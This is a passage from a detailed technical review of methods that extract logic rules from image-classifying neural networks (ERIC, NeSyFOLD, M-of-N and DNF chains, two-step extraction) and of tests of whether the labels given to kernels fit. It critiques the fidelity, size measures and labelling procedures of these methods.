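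Elite BackProp makes the network easier to describe by adding a training penalty that discourages kernels unlikely to be active for any class and reinforces those likely to be. Each class ends up with a few strongly responding "elite" kernels. The researchers set their number in advance, using five per class in most tasks and 20 in the two largest. Because fewer kernels carry the information about each class, FOLD-SE-M needs fewer literals to tell the classes apart.

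The result for the three road scenes is short enough to memorise. One complete list from the preprint is:

1. building1 → street
2. trees1 → forest road
3. sky2 → desert road
4. tree1 → forest road
5. sky1 and not building2 → desert road
6. building2 → street

Rule 3 only applies to images on which building1 and trees1 are both inactive, so sky can indicate a desert road even though forests and streets also have sky above them.

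NeSyFOLD's rule sets are much smaller than ERIC's, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from FOLD-SE-M. Padalkar and colleagues copied ERIC's figures from its papers instead of running it on their own networks, because its code is proprietary. They also started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, whereas Townsend and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The two systems also use different norms, thresholds and rule learners.

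The comparison of NeSyFOLD with and without Elite BackProp is better controlled because the same researchers ran both versions. The table gives size, the number of different kernels in the rules, and fidelity, in that order. The network accuracies are for Padalkar and colleagues' own networks before retraining.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
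| Bathroom, bedroom | 0.97 | 52 / 11 / 0.89 | 28 / 16 / 0.93 | 12 / 8 / 0.93 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | 127 / 33 / not reported | 26 / 16 / 0.94 | 7 / 6 / 0.92 |
| Five kinds of room | 0.85 | 171 / 57 / 0.65 | 131 / 56 / 0.67 | 30 / 12 / 0.70 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.70 | 208 / 85 / 0.39 | 131 / 84 / 0.46 | 65 / 36 / 0.49 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 626 / 232 / 0.73 | 418 / 206 / 0.75 | 99 / 58 / 0.85 |

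Adding classes soon makes the rules worse. With ten kinds of room, even the sparse version needs 65 literals and agrees with the network on only 49% of images. Random guessing would agree on about 10%, but someone who learned all 65 literals would still mispredict the network about half the time. Padalkar and colleagues had tried to make the task easier by learning the rules only from the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently.

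The number of classes can't be the only cause of low fidelity, because the rules for 43 traffic signs have higher fidelity than those for ten rooms. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that kernels learn better from signs because signs have clearer edges. The network also classifies signs more accurately, at 98% compared with 70% for the ten rooms. But ERIC needs 626 literals over 232 kernels for the signs, and even the sparse version needs 99 literals on average. Its fidelity also varies considerably between runs, at 0.85 ± 0.13.

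### Describing a network and replacing part of it

ERIC's rules approximate an existing network, so an organisation could keep using the network and consult the rules to understand it. Padalkar and colleagues also offer NeSyFOLD's rules as an explanation of the network, but they use them to build a new classifier as well. They keep the convolutional layers and replace everything after them with the rules.

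A rule set with a fidelity of 0.94 disagrees with the network on about one answer in seventeen, and one with a fidelity of 0.49 disagrees on more than half. Elite BackProp's rules describe the retrained network, so an engineer who wants to know why a network already in use keeps making a certain mistake may learn little from seven literals about the retrained one.

If the rules replace the last layers, they are an accurate description of that part of the classifier because they are that part. Whichever rule fires is the reason for the answer, so the kernels in that rule are the ones used to reach it. The convolutional layers remain unexplained.

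The sparse rules are less accurate than the original network. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, they are 91% accurate and the network is 96% accurate, so the rules make more than twice as many mistakes. On traffic signs, accuracy drops from 98% to 85%. With ten kinds of room, it drops from 70% to 44%, which makes the rules a poor replacement for the network as well as a poor description of it.

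### Training the literals for the rules

Later work tries to recover the lost accuracy by training networks to produce values that are easy to turn into trues and falses. Padalkar and colleagues do this in their 2025 paper with a new penalty, which works as follows:

1. Assign a fixed number of kernels to each class. In one version they are the kernels with the highest total activation on that class's images, and in another the researchers pick them at random.
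2. For each training image, subtract a kernel's threshold from its norm, and pass the result through a sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.
3. Penalise the network when kernels assigned to the image's class have values far from 1, or when other kernels have values far from 0.

Training minimises this penalty together with the classification error. Most values should then be close to 0 or 1, so rounding them loses little information.

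On average, the best results are 9% more accurate than those of NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, and the rule sets are 53% smaller. Accuracy is within 3% of the original network's. In the earlier paper, rule sets made with Elite BackProp averaged 36 literals across the seven tasks, so a 53% reduction would leave about 17.

*Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to vision transformers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information among all of them, so it has no kernels for a rule to refer to. Padalkar and Gupta replace its final classification layer with a new layer of neurons, which they train to give similar outputs for images of the same class, to keep most neurons inactive on any one image, and to push every value towards 0 or 1. FOLD-SE-M learns rules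 over these neurons.

The paper calls the resulting programs concise and reports accuracy 5.14% higher than a standard vision transformer's, though its introduction gives the figure as 5.5%. Since the rules are more accurate, they must disagree with the standard transformer on some images, so they are better seen as the last stage of a new classifier than as a description of the original transformer.

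### From smaller to more understandable

Neither the ERIC paper nor the NeSyFOLD paper tests whether people understand its rules. Padalkar and colleagues justify size as a measure by citing an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. In the more recent *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) extract rules from networks trained on tables of medical data and also measure size, using the total number of conditions as a "proxy for explainability".

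The inference is reasonable when only rule size changes. If ERIC merges two rules into one that covers exactly the same images, readers have less to learn and lose nothing. But the methods in these comparisons change other things as well as size.

One of them is the structure of the rules. For five kinds of room, the ordinary NeSyFOLD list in the preprint has nine main rules, 50 exceptions and 147 literals. The corresponding sparse list has only 39 literals, but its longest chain of nested exceptions is five deep, compared with four in the ordinary list. The sparse list is probably still easier to read as a whole, but the reader has to resolve that chain before applying the rule for dining rooms, and the number of literals does not reflect this. Padalkar and colleagues remark in the preprint that the rule sets "start to make less intuitive sense" as the number of classes grows, and they link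 this to falling accuracy rather than to size.

A smaller rule set doesn't always have fewer kernels for a reader to learn about. For five kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules have 131 literals and ERIC's have 171, but they use almost the same number of kernels, 56 and 57. A reader who needs a set of pictures to understand each kernel would therefore have almost as much to study with the smaller rule set. For bathrooms and bedrooms, NeSyFOLD's rules are nearly half the size of ERIC's but use more kernels, 16 instead of 11. Elite BackProp reduces the number of kernels in the five-room rules to 12. The number of distinct kernels may be a better measure than size for rules whose conditions are unfamiliar.

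Padalkar and colleagues argue that a large rule set is less of a problem for an expert checking one classification, since a program can print the rule that fired and the conditions that made it true. This is a fair point, but it weakens their own case for using total size as the measure of interpretability.

The most serious problem is that researchers can shrink the rules by making the literals themselves indicate the class. In the 2025 method, a kernel's target on a training image depends only on the image's class. If training succeeded perfectly, a kernel assigned to bathrooms would be active on every bathroom and on nothing else. The rule "kernel 12 is active, therefore bathroom" would then be perfectly accurate with one literal, but useless as an explanation, because "kernel 12 is active" would only mean that the network has classified the image as a bathroom. Such a kernel could respond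 to toilets in some photographs and shower curtains in others, and a reader couldn't tell which from the rule. Padalkar and Gupta similarly encourage each neuron in their transformer to be active mainly for images of one class.

Real kernels are less extreme than this, and those in a sparse network may still respond to beds or trees. Padalkar and colleagues expect sparse training to make kernels respond to fewer and more specific things. That would make the rules easier to understand, but rule size and fidelity cannot show whether it has happened, because a kernel that detects bathtubs and one that detects bathroom features in general can produce rules with the same scores.

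Rules with named conditions don't leave this doubt. *A Fuzzy Rule-based Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Pipe Severity Prediction in Sewer Networks* (2026) also uses a decision tree to obtain rules about images. Its 19 rules grade the severity of damage to sewer pipes, and their literals are 14 defect codes rather than kernels. An inspector who knows the codes can look for each defect in the photograph, though a classifier may have detected it wrongly.

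## Measurements of rules extracted layer by layer

If a reader doesn't know what a kernel detects, one solution is to extract rules for that kernel too, then for the kernels those rules refer to, and so on down to the pixels. This is only useful if each layer's rules are simple enough to follow and accurate enough to trust.

### Errors and thresholds along the chain

A mistake in one layer's rules passes a false condition to the next layer's rules. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units, the rule for each unit is correct on 99% of images, and the mistakes are independent. All 100 rules would then be correct together on only about 37% of images. Odense therefore warns that rules can be highly accurate individually but have very low fidelity as a set, if fidelity requires every rule to be correct.

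The final answer can still be correct despite some of these mistakes. An M-of-N rule holds when at least M of its N conditions are true, so one wrong condition doesn't always change the result. If four conditions of a 3-of-6 rule are true and an error lower down makes one of them false, the rule still holds. If only three were true, the same error makes the rule fail. How much these mistakes affect a chain depends on how often its rules are this close to failing, which is hard to predict without testing the chain.

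Thresholds can also prevent rules from being chained across layers. Odense and Garcez choose the threshold for each condition separately for each rule. One rule might require unit 7 to be above 0.9, while the rule for unit 7 only establishes that it is above 0.5, which isn't enough to satisfy the first rule. Chaining the rules requires a single threshold for each unit. Odense describes ways to choose one, but the simplest, averaging the different thresholds, may lower fidelity.

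Odense and Garcez avoid both difficulties by testing each layer's rules separately, using the network to compute the layer's true inputs. Their results therefore show how good each layer's rules would be if everything below them were perfect. Odense did not chain the rules together because he expected the chain to be "bottlenecked by their least accurate layer", which he inferred from the single-layer results.

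### How complex a rule each layer needs

To explain a unit, Odense and Garcez turn each of its inputs into a condition, which they negate if the connecting weight is negative. They rank the conditions by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule that uses the top N conditions. This reduces an exponential number of candidates to roughly the square of the number of inputs. They keep the rule with the lowest value of

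error + β × complexity

Here the error is the share of test examples on which the rule and the network disagree about the unit, and β is a number that sets how much simplicity counts. Complexity starts from the number of literals in the rule when written out as ordinary if-then rules. Odense and Garcez then put this number on a logarithmic scale:

complexity = log(literals in the rule) ÷ log(literals in the longest M-of-N rule possible for that unit)

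In Odense's example, a unit in the first layer of a network for pictures of clothing has 25 inputs, one for each pixel in a five-by-five patch. Its longest possible M-of-N rule has about 67.6 million literals when written out.

| Rule | Literals when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-6 | 60 | 0.227 | 6.1% |
| 2-of-4 | 12 | 0.138 | 7.7% |
| 2-of-3 | 6 | 0.099 | 10.0% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 33.0% |

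Among these four rules, a β of 0.1 selects the 3-of-6 rule and a β of 0.5 selects the 2-of-4 rule. Even the most complex of the four uses only 6 of the 25 pixels.

The main experiment uses three networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each has two convolutional layers with 16 and 8 kernels, a fully connected layer of 128 units, and a final layer with one unit per digit. Two of the networks differ only in the activation function of their convolutional layers. One uses the usual ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The other uses tanh, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, so large values come out nearly the same.

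The lowest error that rules can achieve in each layer is about the same for both networks, but in the first three layers, much simpler rules come close to it for the tanh network. Odense and Garcez suspect this is because tanh leaves fewer inputs with only a slight effect. A short rule can leave out any one of these inputs with little harm, but leaving out several can change the result.

In both networks the 128-unit layer is much harder to explain than the two convolutional layers, and Odense and Garcez consider only the final layer's rules acceptably accurate and comprehensible. They also find that rules of this kind "of any level of complexity" cannot reduce the error in the hidden layers below a certain minimum. This hurts the prospects of a chain more than a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy would, because even a reader willing to study enormous rules wouldn't get an accurate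 account of the hidden layers.

The search method may account for part of the floor. On small networks, Odense and Garcez compared their rules with those from CORELS, a much slower algorithm that finds the best possible rules within set limits. For the first layer of a network that rates used cars, CORELS's rules were 93.4% accurate, while theirs, of similar complexity, were 90.3% accurate. For the second layer, the figures were 99.05% and 98.4%. Better rules may therefore exist for the MNIST networks too, but those networks are too large for CORELS to check. Odense also suggests allowing each unit more than two values, which would probably improve accuracy but make the rules longer.

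### Rules for the final layer

Odense and Garcez repeated the final-layer test on two more convolutional networks, one for the clothing pictures and one for photographs of 40 people's faces. Each cell shows the rules' average accuracy, then their average complexity.

| Pictures | Units feeding the final layer | No penalty for complexity (β = 0) | Small penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 256 | 100% / 0.03 | 99.9% / 0.024 |
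| Handwritten digits | 128 | 99.6% / 0.7 | 98.7% / 0.06 |
| Clothing | 1,024 | 99.3% / 0.28 | 98.8% / 0.06 |

A small penalty makes the digit rules far simpler and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. For a unit with 128 inputs, a 45-of-90 rule has a complexity of about 0.7, and a 4-of-8 rule about 0.06. Someone with the activations could check the 4-of-8 rule by hand in a minute. In their text, Odense and Garcez give the error of the digit rules as "0.013%". The percent sign is probably a mistake, since an accuracy of 98.7% means an error of 0.013 as a proportion, or 1.3%.

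However, the complexity scores are not comparable between networks, because each is scaled to the longest rule possible for that number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, a 30-of-60 rule also scores about 0.06. The digit and clothing rules therefore have the same score in the table, although a typical clothing rule could have several times as many conditions. The unscaled count would be more informative, because a reader has to check the conditions themselves.

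The accuracies should also be compared with a baseline. Each final-layer rule concerns a single class, so a rule that never holds is right for 90% of images if the ten digits are equally common, and for 97.5% if the 40 faces are. The extracted rules are well above these baselines, but their accuracies are averages over separate rules. If each of the ten digit rules is wrong on about 1.3% of images, all ten could be right on as few as 87% of images, when their errors never overlap, or as many as 98.7%, when they always do.

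### The layer above the autoencoder

In their abstract, Odense and Garcez describe the final layer as "highly explainable" in both convolutional networks and autoencoders, but in the body of the paper they report the opposite for the autoencoder.

An autoencoder learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it, without being told what the image shows. Odense and Garcez trained the first three layers of their third MNIST network this way, then trained a final layer to recognise digits from the result. The hidden layers were easier to explain than those of the other networks in most respects. At medium complexity, for example, their rules had an error of 6.1%, compared with 6.6% for the tanh network, although the tanh network's rules were more accurate when they had to be very simple. But Odense and Garcez found no accurate rules of any complexity for the final layer.

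The body of the paper is the better source because it reports the experiment's results. Odense's thesis also limits the favourable claim to networks trained end to end, in which the class labels guide the training of every layer. All three networks in the table above appear to have been trained this way.

Odense and Garcez leave the cause for further investigation. One plausible explanation is that end-to-end training pushes the last hidden layer to separate the classes, so that a few units are enough to identify each one. An autoencoder's units only need to preserve the image, and information about which digit it shows may be spread across all 128 of them. If so, the final layer's rules are simple partly because the earlier layers have already separated the digits, and short rules over its units would reveal little about how the network tells digits apart.

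### One formula for each filter

The Deep Convolutional DNF Learner starts from networks that Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021), in *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, train with hidden units that output only one of two values. This avoids one source of error in ERIC, whose thresholds discard how strongly a kernel responds, but it makes the network less expressive.

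DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative, called a term, is a set of literals joined by "and". For example, (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ or (not x₁ and not x₂) has three terms. The method builds its chain from the bottom:

1. Convert each image to black and white dots, much as a newspaper prints photographs.
2. For each filter in the first layer, learn a formula that predicts the filter's output from the patch of dots under it.
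3. Slide these formulas across the images, as the network slides its filters, and use the results as inputs for learning the second layer's formulas.
4. Learn a formula for the network's answer from the results of the second layer.

Each formula slides across the image, so its length depends on the size of the filter rather than the size of the image. The max-pooling layer between steps 3 and 4, which shrinks the feature maps, needs no learning because taking the maximum of several true-or-false values is the same as joining them with "or".

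Each later formula is learned from the outputs of earlier formulas, including their mistakes, but its target is still the network's own output. Later formulas may therefore compensate for earlier mistakes. Odense and Garcez's rules cannot do this, because they are always learned from the network's actual values.

Burkhardt and colleagues tested the chain on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The task in each test was to decide whether an image belonged to one particular class, and half of the images did. For comparison, they also learned formulas that predict the network's answer from the pixels, without using the hidden layers. The chain agreed with the network more often than these formulas did on all three collections.

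Extracting rules through the hidden layers therefore preserved more of the network's behaviour than skipping those layers did, despite the accumulated errors. The size of the benefit is less clear. The published version reports the largest advantage on CIFAR-10, but the preprint, *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2020), reports only a slight advantage there and suggests that the network's poor performance makes it harder to imitate. The networks had only two convolutional layers, and in the published version the rules were less accurate than the network on every dataset.

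In the preprint's tests of agreement with the network, a formula could have up to 40 terms, and every filter had a formula. Burkhardt and colleagues concede in both versions of the paper that, on real data, the formulas are large for people to inspect. They consider the formulas most promising for formal checking by computer.

### Pictures of formulas

One advantage of a formula over pixels is that a person can draw it, unlike a rule about kernels in later layers. Burkhardt and colleagues draw one picture for each term, with a pixel in white if it must be true, black if it must be false, and grey if it doesn't matter. In their example, the formula for a nine-pixel filter is (x₆ and not x₈) or x₉. The first picture has pixel 6 in white, pixel 8 in black and the rest in grey. The second has pixel 9 in white and the rest in grey. The formula holds wherever at least one picture fits the patch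 under the filter, which anyone can check by eye.

The pictures for handwritten digits were much less informative when the formula had few terms, and many showed only a single pixel. Each term then has to fit many different ways of writing a 3, so it can probably keep only the few conditions that those images share. One well-placed pixel can help to distinguish a 3 from other digits without looking like a 3. Burkhardt and colleagues call such rules discriminative, as opposed to characteristic rules, which describe what the members of a class look like.

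Allowing more terms produced more characteristic rules, because each term could then cover a small group of similar images and keep more of their common pixels. But the preprint used 150 terms, which would mean 150 pictures, so it added them all together pixel by pixel and rescaled the result. This produced a single blurred shape that looked like a typical digit or piece of clothing.

The combined picture is easier to look at, but it no longer represents the rule accurately. For example, the formula "(A and B) or (not A and not B)" holds when two pixels match. Each pixel is white in one picture and black in the other, so both turn grey in the sum, as if they were irrelevant, although the formula depends entirely on them. Combining the pictures also removes information about which conditions belong together, so "(A and B) or (C and D)" gives the same combined picture as "(A and D) or (C and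 B)". Some of what remains is noise, because the learner starts from random terms. Burkhardt and colleagues point out that terms it never improved are visible in some of the pictures.

A more basic limit on what the pictures can explain is that they come from a separate, simpler network with one convolutional layer, whose filter is as large as the whole image. The formula for that filter is in effect the formula for the entire classifier, so there is no chain of formulas to follow. For MNIST, smaller filters did not give interpretable pictures. In a normal network, the filters are small, and the second layer's inputs are the outputs of other formulas instead of pixels. A white square there would mean that some other formula holds at that position, and the reader would need to look up that formula's pictures as well.

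In the preprint, Burkhardt and colleagues claim that their pictures are "more easily identifiable by the human eye" than pictures of the network's own filters. In the published version, they withdraw this claim, describe the two kinds of picture as comparable, and emphasise that they are not trying to show that theirs are more interpretable. They did not test any readers in either version, so the judgments in both are their own.

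They also tried replacing their formula learner with a decision tree. This made the rules more accurate, but they found the resulting pictures "subjectively, harder to interpret". They could have tested this with a simple experiment, asking people to name the digit in each picture. To test whether people understood the *rule*, they would also have had to ask which new images satisfy it, because someone can recognise a blurred 3 without knowing which 3s the rule would miss.

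### Longer chains and a shortcut

Townsend and colleagues used ERIC to produce chains of rules in a much deeper network, VGG16. They started with rules over the thirteenth and last convolutional layer, then added one layer at a time down to the eighth. To classify an image with such a chain, they compute true-or-false values from the network only for the lowest layer included. Rules determine the values for all the layers above it, where a kernel counts as inactive unless a rule makes it active.

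Accuracy fell as they added layers, though they describe it as "reasonable". The number of literals grew exponentially, even though they had limited rule length more strictly by requiring each branch of the decision tree to hold at least 10% of its parent's images, instead of 1%. Without the stricter limit, the number of possible combinations would have become unmanageable. The stricter limit, as well as the extra layers, may have caused some of the loss of accuracy.

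Even the longest chain ends at kernels in the eighth layer, with seven convolutional layers between them and the pixels. Townsend and colleagues labelled kernels only in the thirteenth layer, so a reader who follows the rules down to learn what "crowd" means will find only unlabelled kernels.

*A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN* (Bologna and Fossati, 2020) reduces layer-by-layer extraction to two steps. Its MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which pass 512 numbers to the layers that make the decision. The first step extracts rules about those numbers, with conditions such as "this filter's response at this position is above this threshold". For each of these rules, the second step extracts rules about pixels that identify which images satisfy it, without describing the first convolutional layer separately. The rules are unordered, so a reader can examine each one without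 considering the ones before it.

The first step gives 1,570 rules with an average of 11.6 conditions, or about 18,000 literals, and a fidelity of 98.27%. The second step makes the account much longer. Bologna and Fossati show results for four of the 1,570 rules:

| Digit | Training images that satisfy the rule | Pixel rules needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,479 | 157 |
| 2 | 608 | 124 |
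| 7 | 873 | 204 |
| 8 | 496 | 218 |

These four rules alone become 703 rules about pixels. Nobody could read the complete set, but a person could examine the few that apply to a particular image.

Bologna and Fossati illustrate each pixel rule with the average of the training images that satisfy it. They overlay a green dot where a pixel must be above a threshold and a red dot where a pixel must be at or below a threshold. This improves on a sum of pictures in one respect, because the dots show one rule's conditions and the blurred background shows the kind of image it applies to. Many of the red dots lie just outside the strokes. For the digit 8, several lie in the lower hole, which must be dark for the digit to be an 8. However, the method finds only the pixels, and the description "lower hole" comes from people looking at the picture, as Bologna and Fossati acknowledge.

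People find it harder to give such descriptions of photographs of skin lesions. Bologna and Fossati shrank these from 224 by 224 pixels in colour to 28 by 28 in grey and trained a network to separate malignant from benign lesions. They converted one first-step rule for malignant lesions into 67 pixel rules, and each of the 18 they illustrate covers only three or four training images. Four photographs that satisfy one of these rules look very different. Bologna and Fossati suggest that more red dots in the dark area might indicate malignancy, but leave open whether doctors would consider the conditions relevant.

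The pixel rules did reveal one suspicious pattern. A rule for benign lesions requires fairly dark pixels in the top left corner of the photograph. Many of the benign training photographs have a dark corner, which Bologna and Fossati think may result from how the photographs were taken. A rule about filter responses wouldn't have revealed this. An engineer could change the corner pixels and check the network's answer to test whether the network relies on them or the rule merely reflects a pattern in the photographs.

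### What a reader can see at each depth

Bologna and Fossati also extracted rules at different depths of a single network, which isolates the effect of depth better than comparing different methods does. The network is small, has no convolutions, and diagnoses thyroid disease from 21 items of information about a patient. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| What the conditions refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
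|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's information | 38.3 | 4.3 | 98.5% |
| First hidden layer | 79.7 | 4.1 | 98.3% |
| Second hidden layer | 9.8 | 2.6 | 99.7% |

Rules about the second hidden layer are the fewest, shortest and most faithful. Their accuracy is 97.4%, slightly below the 97.9% of the rules about the patient's information. Bologna and Fossati describe the second-layer rules as "not easy to understand", because their conditions are activation values, and consider the rules about the patient's information the most interpretable. They did not test this on readers, but it is hard to disagree with. The rules about the first hidden layer have neither advantage, since they are the most numerous and their conditions are also activation values.

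Images show a similar pattern, except that the lowest-level conditions are about pixels instead of a patient. In the first layer, a researcher can show people exactly what a rule requires. Odense and Garcez also use white, black and grey to draw their rules over five-by-five patches, but white means that a pixel must be above its own threshold, not that it must be bright. The drawing is precise, but it covers a patch too small to contain a bed or a crowd.

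Much less can be shown for the middle layers, because a drawing of a rule would refer to other filters. Odense and Garcez's measurements also suggest that the rule may be inaccurate however long it is. Odense compares these layers to human perception, which people can't put into words either. He points out that it would be hopeless to explain a circle in terms of pixels, but easy to explain it to someone who already has the idea of a semicircle. That explanation works because people know the word "semicircle", whereas a rule that defines "crowd" by five kernels in the twelfth layer contains no familiar terms.

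Rules extracted from the top of the network can be short and still match most of its answers, at least when class labels guided the training of every layer. These are the rules most worth reading, but no existing layer-by-layer chain of rules explains their conditions in a form that a person could follow. Readers have to learn what the conditions mean in some other way, and for deep kernels they usually do so by looking at exemplar images, the ones that activate a kernel most strongly.

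## Tests of whether the labels given to kernels fit

Most published rules give readers a word for each kernel, such as "crowd" or "bed", instead of exemplar images. Readers will probably take a word like "crowd" at face value, whereas they would know to find out what the code LW means. Researchers can test a label by checking how the kernel responds to photographs they did not use to choose the label.

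### Labels chosen by eye

When Townsend and colleagues labelled ERIC's kernels from their exemplars, some labels were easy to choose. For example, three kernels respond most strongly to streets, but the images for one show unobstructed walls, those for another show cars, and those for the third show crowds. They found kernels 269 and 88 harder to label. They named 269 "TreesMisc" and settled on "grey" for 88 because some of its ten images have large grey areas. One of their translated rules is "grey, treetops and an animal, therefore forest", and they explain it by remarking that streets can also contain animals or a grey surface. This explanation treats "grey" as a surface in the scene, though they chose the label for a colour in some of the images.

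The researchers did not test the labels on other photographs or ask a second person to choose labels independently. They consider the labels less important to their argument than the fact that different kernels respond to visibly different sets of images. That is fair if the aim is to show that rules can approximate a network, but readers who want to understand the rules have to rely on the labels.

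The exemplars for the crowd kernel, kernel 334, all come from the street class, so the kernel might be responding to something else about busy streets, such as shopfronts. The forest photograph that the crowd-and-grass rule misclassified helps to test this because it shows people away from a street. Kernel 334 must have responded to that photograph more strongly than average for the rule to apply. This is only one image, but it supports the label better than ten more street photographs would.

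### Labels from annotated objects

Hand labelling is slow and depends on what the labeller notices. In *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, Ferreira dos Santos (2025) argues that an explanation should not need a person to interpret it, because interpretation can add bias and error. The thesis uses an automatic method, Network Dissection, to identify the concepts a network has learned, then relates them to one another and learns rules from them.

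Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) requires photographs in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each object, part, material, texture or colour. The method enlarges a kernel's feature map to the size of the photograph, keeps the most active region and compares it with each marked area. The score is the intersection over union, the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. The kernel receives the label with the highest score, or no label if that score is too low.

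In networks trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found mainly colours and textures in the early layers, while detectors for objects and their parts were most common in the last convolutional layer. Labels such as "bed" are therefore most likely to fit in that layer, which is the one ERIC and NeSyFOLD usually use. If a chain of rules continued down into earlier layers, the same method would increasingly produce labels like "striped" or "green".

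Padalkar and colleagues developed a similar procedure for NeSyFOLD. It labels each kernel in the rules as follows:

1. Find the ten annotated photographs with the highest norms for this kernel.
2. Enlarge the kernel's feature map for each photograph and keep only the active region.
3. Score each concept by dividing the number of its pixels inside the active region by the total number of pixels in the region.
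4. Add up each concept's scores over the ten photographs and rescale them so that they can be compared.
5. Label the kernel with the highest-scoring concept and any others within a set margin of it.

In the paper's example, a kernel scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. Its label is "cabinets1_door1" with a margin of 0.1, but would be "cabinets1" with a margin of 0.05.

They call the score in step 3 intersection over union, but their formula divides by the area of the active region, not the union. This should favour large objects. Suppose a kernel responds to beds, and its active region also covers part of the wall behind a bed. In the invented example below, the active region has an area of 100.

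| Object | Area inside the active region | Area in the whole photograph | Score by the printed formula | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 50 | 600 | 0.50 | 50 ÷ 650 = 0.08 |
| Bed | 40 | 100 | 0.40 | 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25 |
| Lamp | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 10 ÷ 110 = 0.09 |

The printed formula labels this kernel "wall", while intersection over union labels it "bed", because most of the wall lies outside the region the kernel responds to.

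The advantage for large objects is an inference from the formula, and Padalkar and colleagues don't test it. Their printed rules give it some support. In the ordinary NeSyFOLD list for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the labels of 15 of the 33 kernels include "wall", and in seven of these it is the only object. But floors are large too, and "floor" appears in only one label, so size can't be the whole explanation.

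The labels for road scenes are stranger. In the ordinary list for desert roads, forest roads and streets, 15 of the 18 kernels are called "building", including building7, which indicates a desert road, and building8, which indicates a forest road. The size of buildings doesn't explain this either, since trees and sky also fill much of these photographs. A possible cause is that only a few photographs of each class have annotations. If very few of those show forest roads, even a kernel that responds to forests may have mostly streets in its top ten. Because of the wrong label, someone who read "a building, therefore a desert road" might conclude that the network had learned something absurd.

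The procedure can produce sensible labels, such as those in the six-rule list for a sparse network trained on the same three classes.

### The adherence test

Padalkar and colleagues tested their labels on three tasks. For each task, they used one set of rules from an ordinary network and one from a sparse network. They took test images that the rules had classified correctly and found the rule that fired for each. For every active kernel in that rule, they looked at the part of the image inside the kernel's active region. They counted the kernel as adhering to its label if they could see at least one of the label's concepts there.

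Adherence increased as they widened the margin from 0.05 to 0.2. They point out that this is expected because a wider margin puts more concepts in each label. For example, if each concept were visible in 60% of regions, independently of the others, a label with one concept would score 60% and a label with three would score about 94%. A label that listed every object in a house would score close to 100% on indoor scenes but give the reader no information about the kernel.

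Kernels in the sparse networks adhered to their labels more often overall than kernels in the other networks, even though the sparse networks' labels contained fewer concepts at every margin. Longer labels therefore can't explain the difference, which supports the view that sparse training makes kernels respond to more specific things.

The test is lenient in other ways. The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing each label. They did not measure how often a randomly chosen label would have passed, and "wall" would pass for many regions of an indoor photograph. They also left out misclassified images, where a kernel is more likely to have responded to the wrong thing. They examined only active kernels, so the test could not reveal a bed kernel that stays inactive when there is a bed in the room.

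### A cabinet but no cabinet

One NeSyFOLD rule for kitchens applies if cabinet2 is active, unless cabinet4, cabinet8 and wall2 are all inactive. If the labels are read literally, the exception blocks the rule for a room with "a cabinet, but no cabinet, no cabinet and no wall".

The translation is contradictory, but the rule isn't, because two kernels can both respond to cabinets and still differ in which cabinets they respond to, or how strongly. For instance, one might respond to kitchen cupboards above a worktop and the other to the cabinet under a bathroom sink. A reader can tell from "cabinet2 and not cabinet4" that some such difference affects the answer, but not what the difference is, because the labels differ only in their serial numbers, which mean no more than LW. To find out, the reader would have to go back to the exemplar images.

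The ordinary list for road scenes has a rule that contradicts itself more openly: "not building13, and building3, therefore street". The negation has no effect, because an earlier rule classifies every image that reaches it with building13 active as a street. But the label doesn't show this, so a reader has to study the order of the rules to discover it.

### Labels from a concept hierarchy

In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues test their labels on new photographs. They study the 64 neurons of a dense layer, which follows the convolutional layers and outputs one number per neuron instead of a feature map. The network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers.

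Concept Induction treats labelling as a problem in logic. For each neuron, it takes a positive set of images that produce at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, and a negative set that produce at most 20%. The images have tags for the objects in them, and the method matches these tags to a hierarchy of about two million concepts drawn from Wikipedia. It looks for a description that is true of the positive images and false of the negative ones. The description can combine two concepts, as in "footboard and chain".

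The method ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of images that a description sorts correctly. Each of the 50 neurons that responded to any image received a label with a coverage of at least 0.96. High coverage could mean very little if negative images greatly outnumber positive ones. With five positive and 995 negative images, for example, a description that fits none of the images would have a coverage of 0.995.

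Dalal and colleagues therefore searched Google Images for each label and ran the images through the network. They used 80% of the images to decide whether to accept the label and kept the rest for a statistical test. They accepted a label if at least 80% of the images in the first group activated its neuron, which left 20 neurons with accepted labels. For neuron 1, labelled "cross_walk", 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) activated the neuron. Some of the rejected labels failed badly. None of the new pictures for "paper towels and jar" activated its neuron, although the label had a coverage of 0.999.

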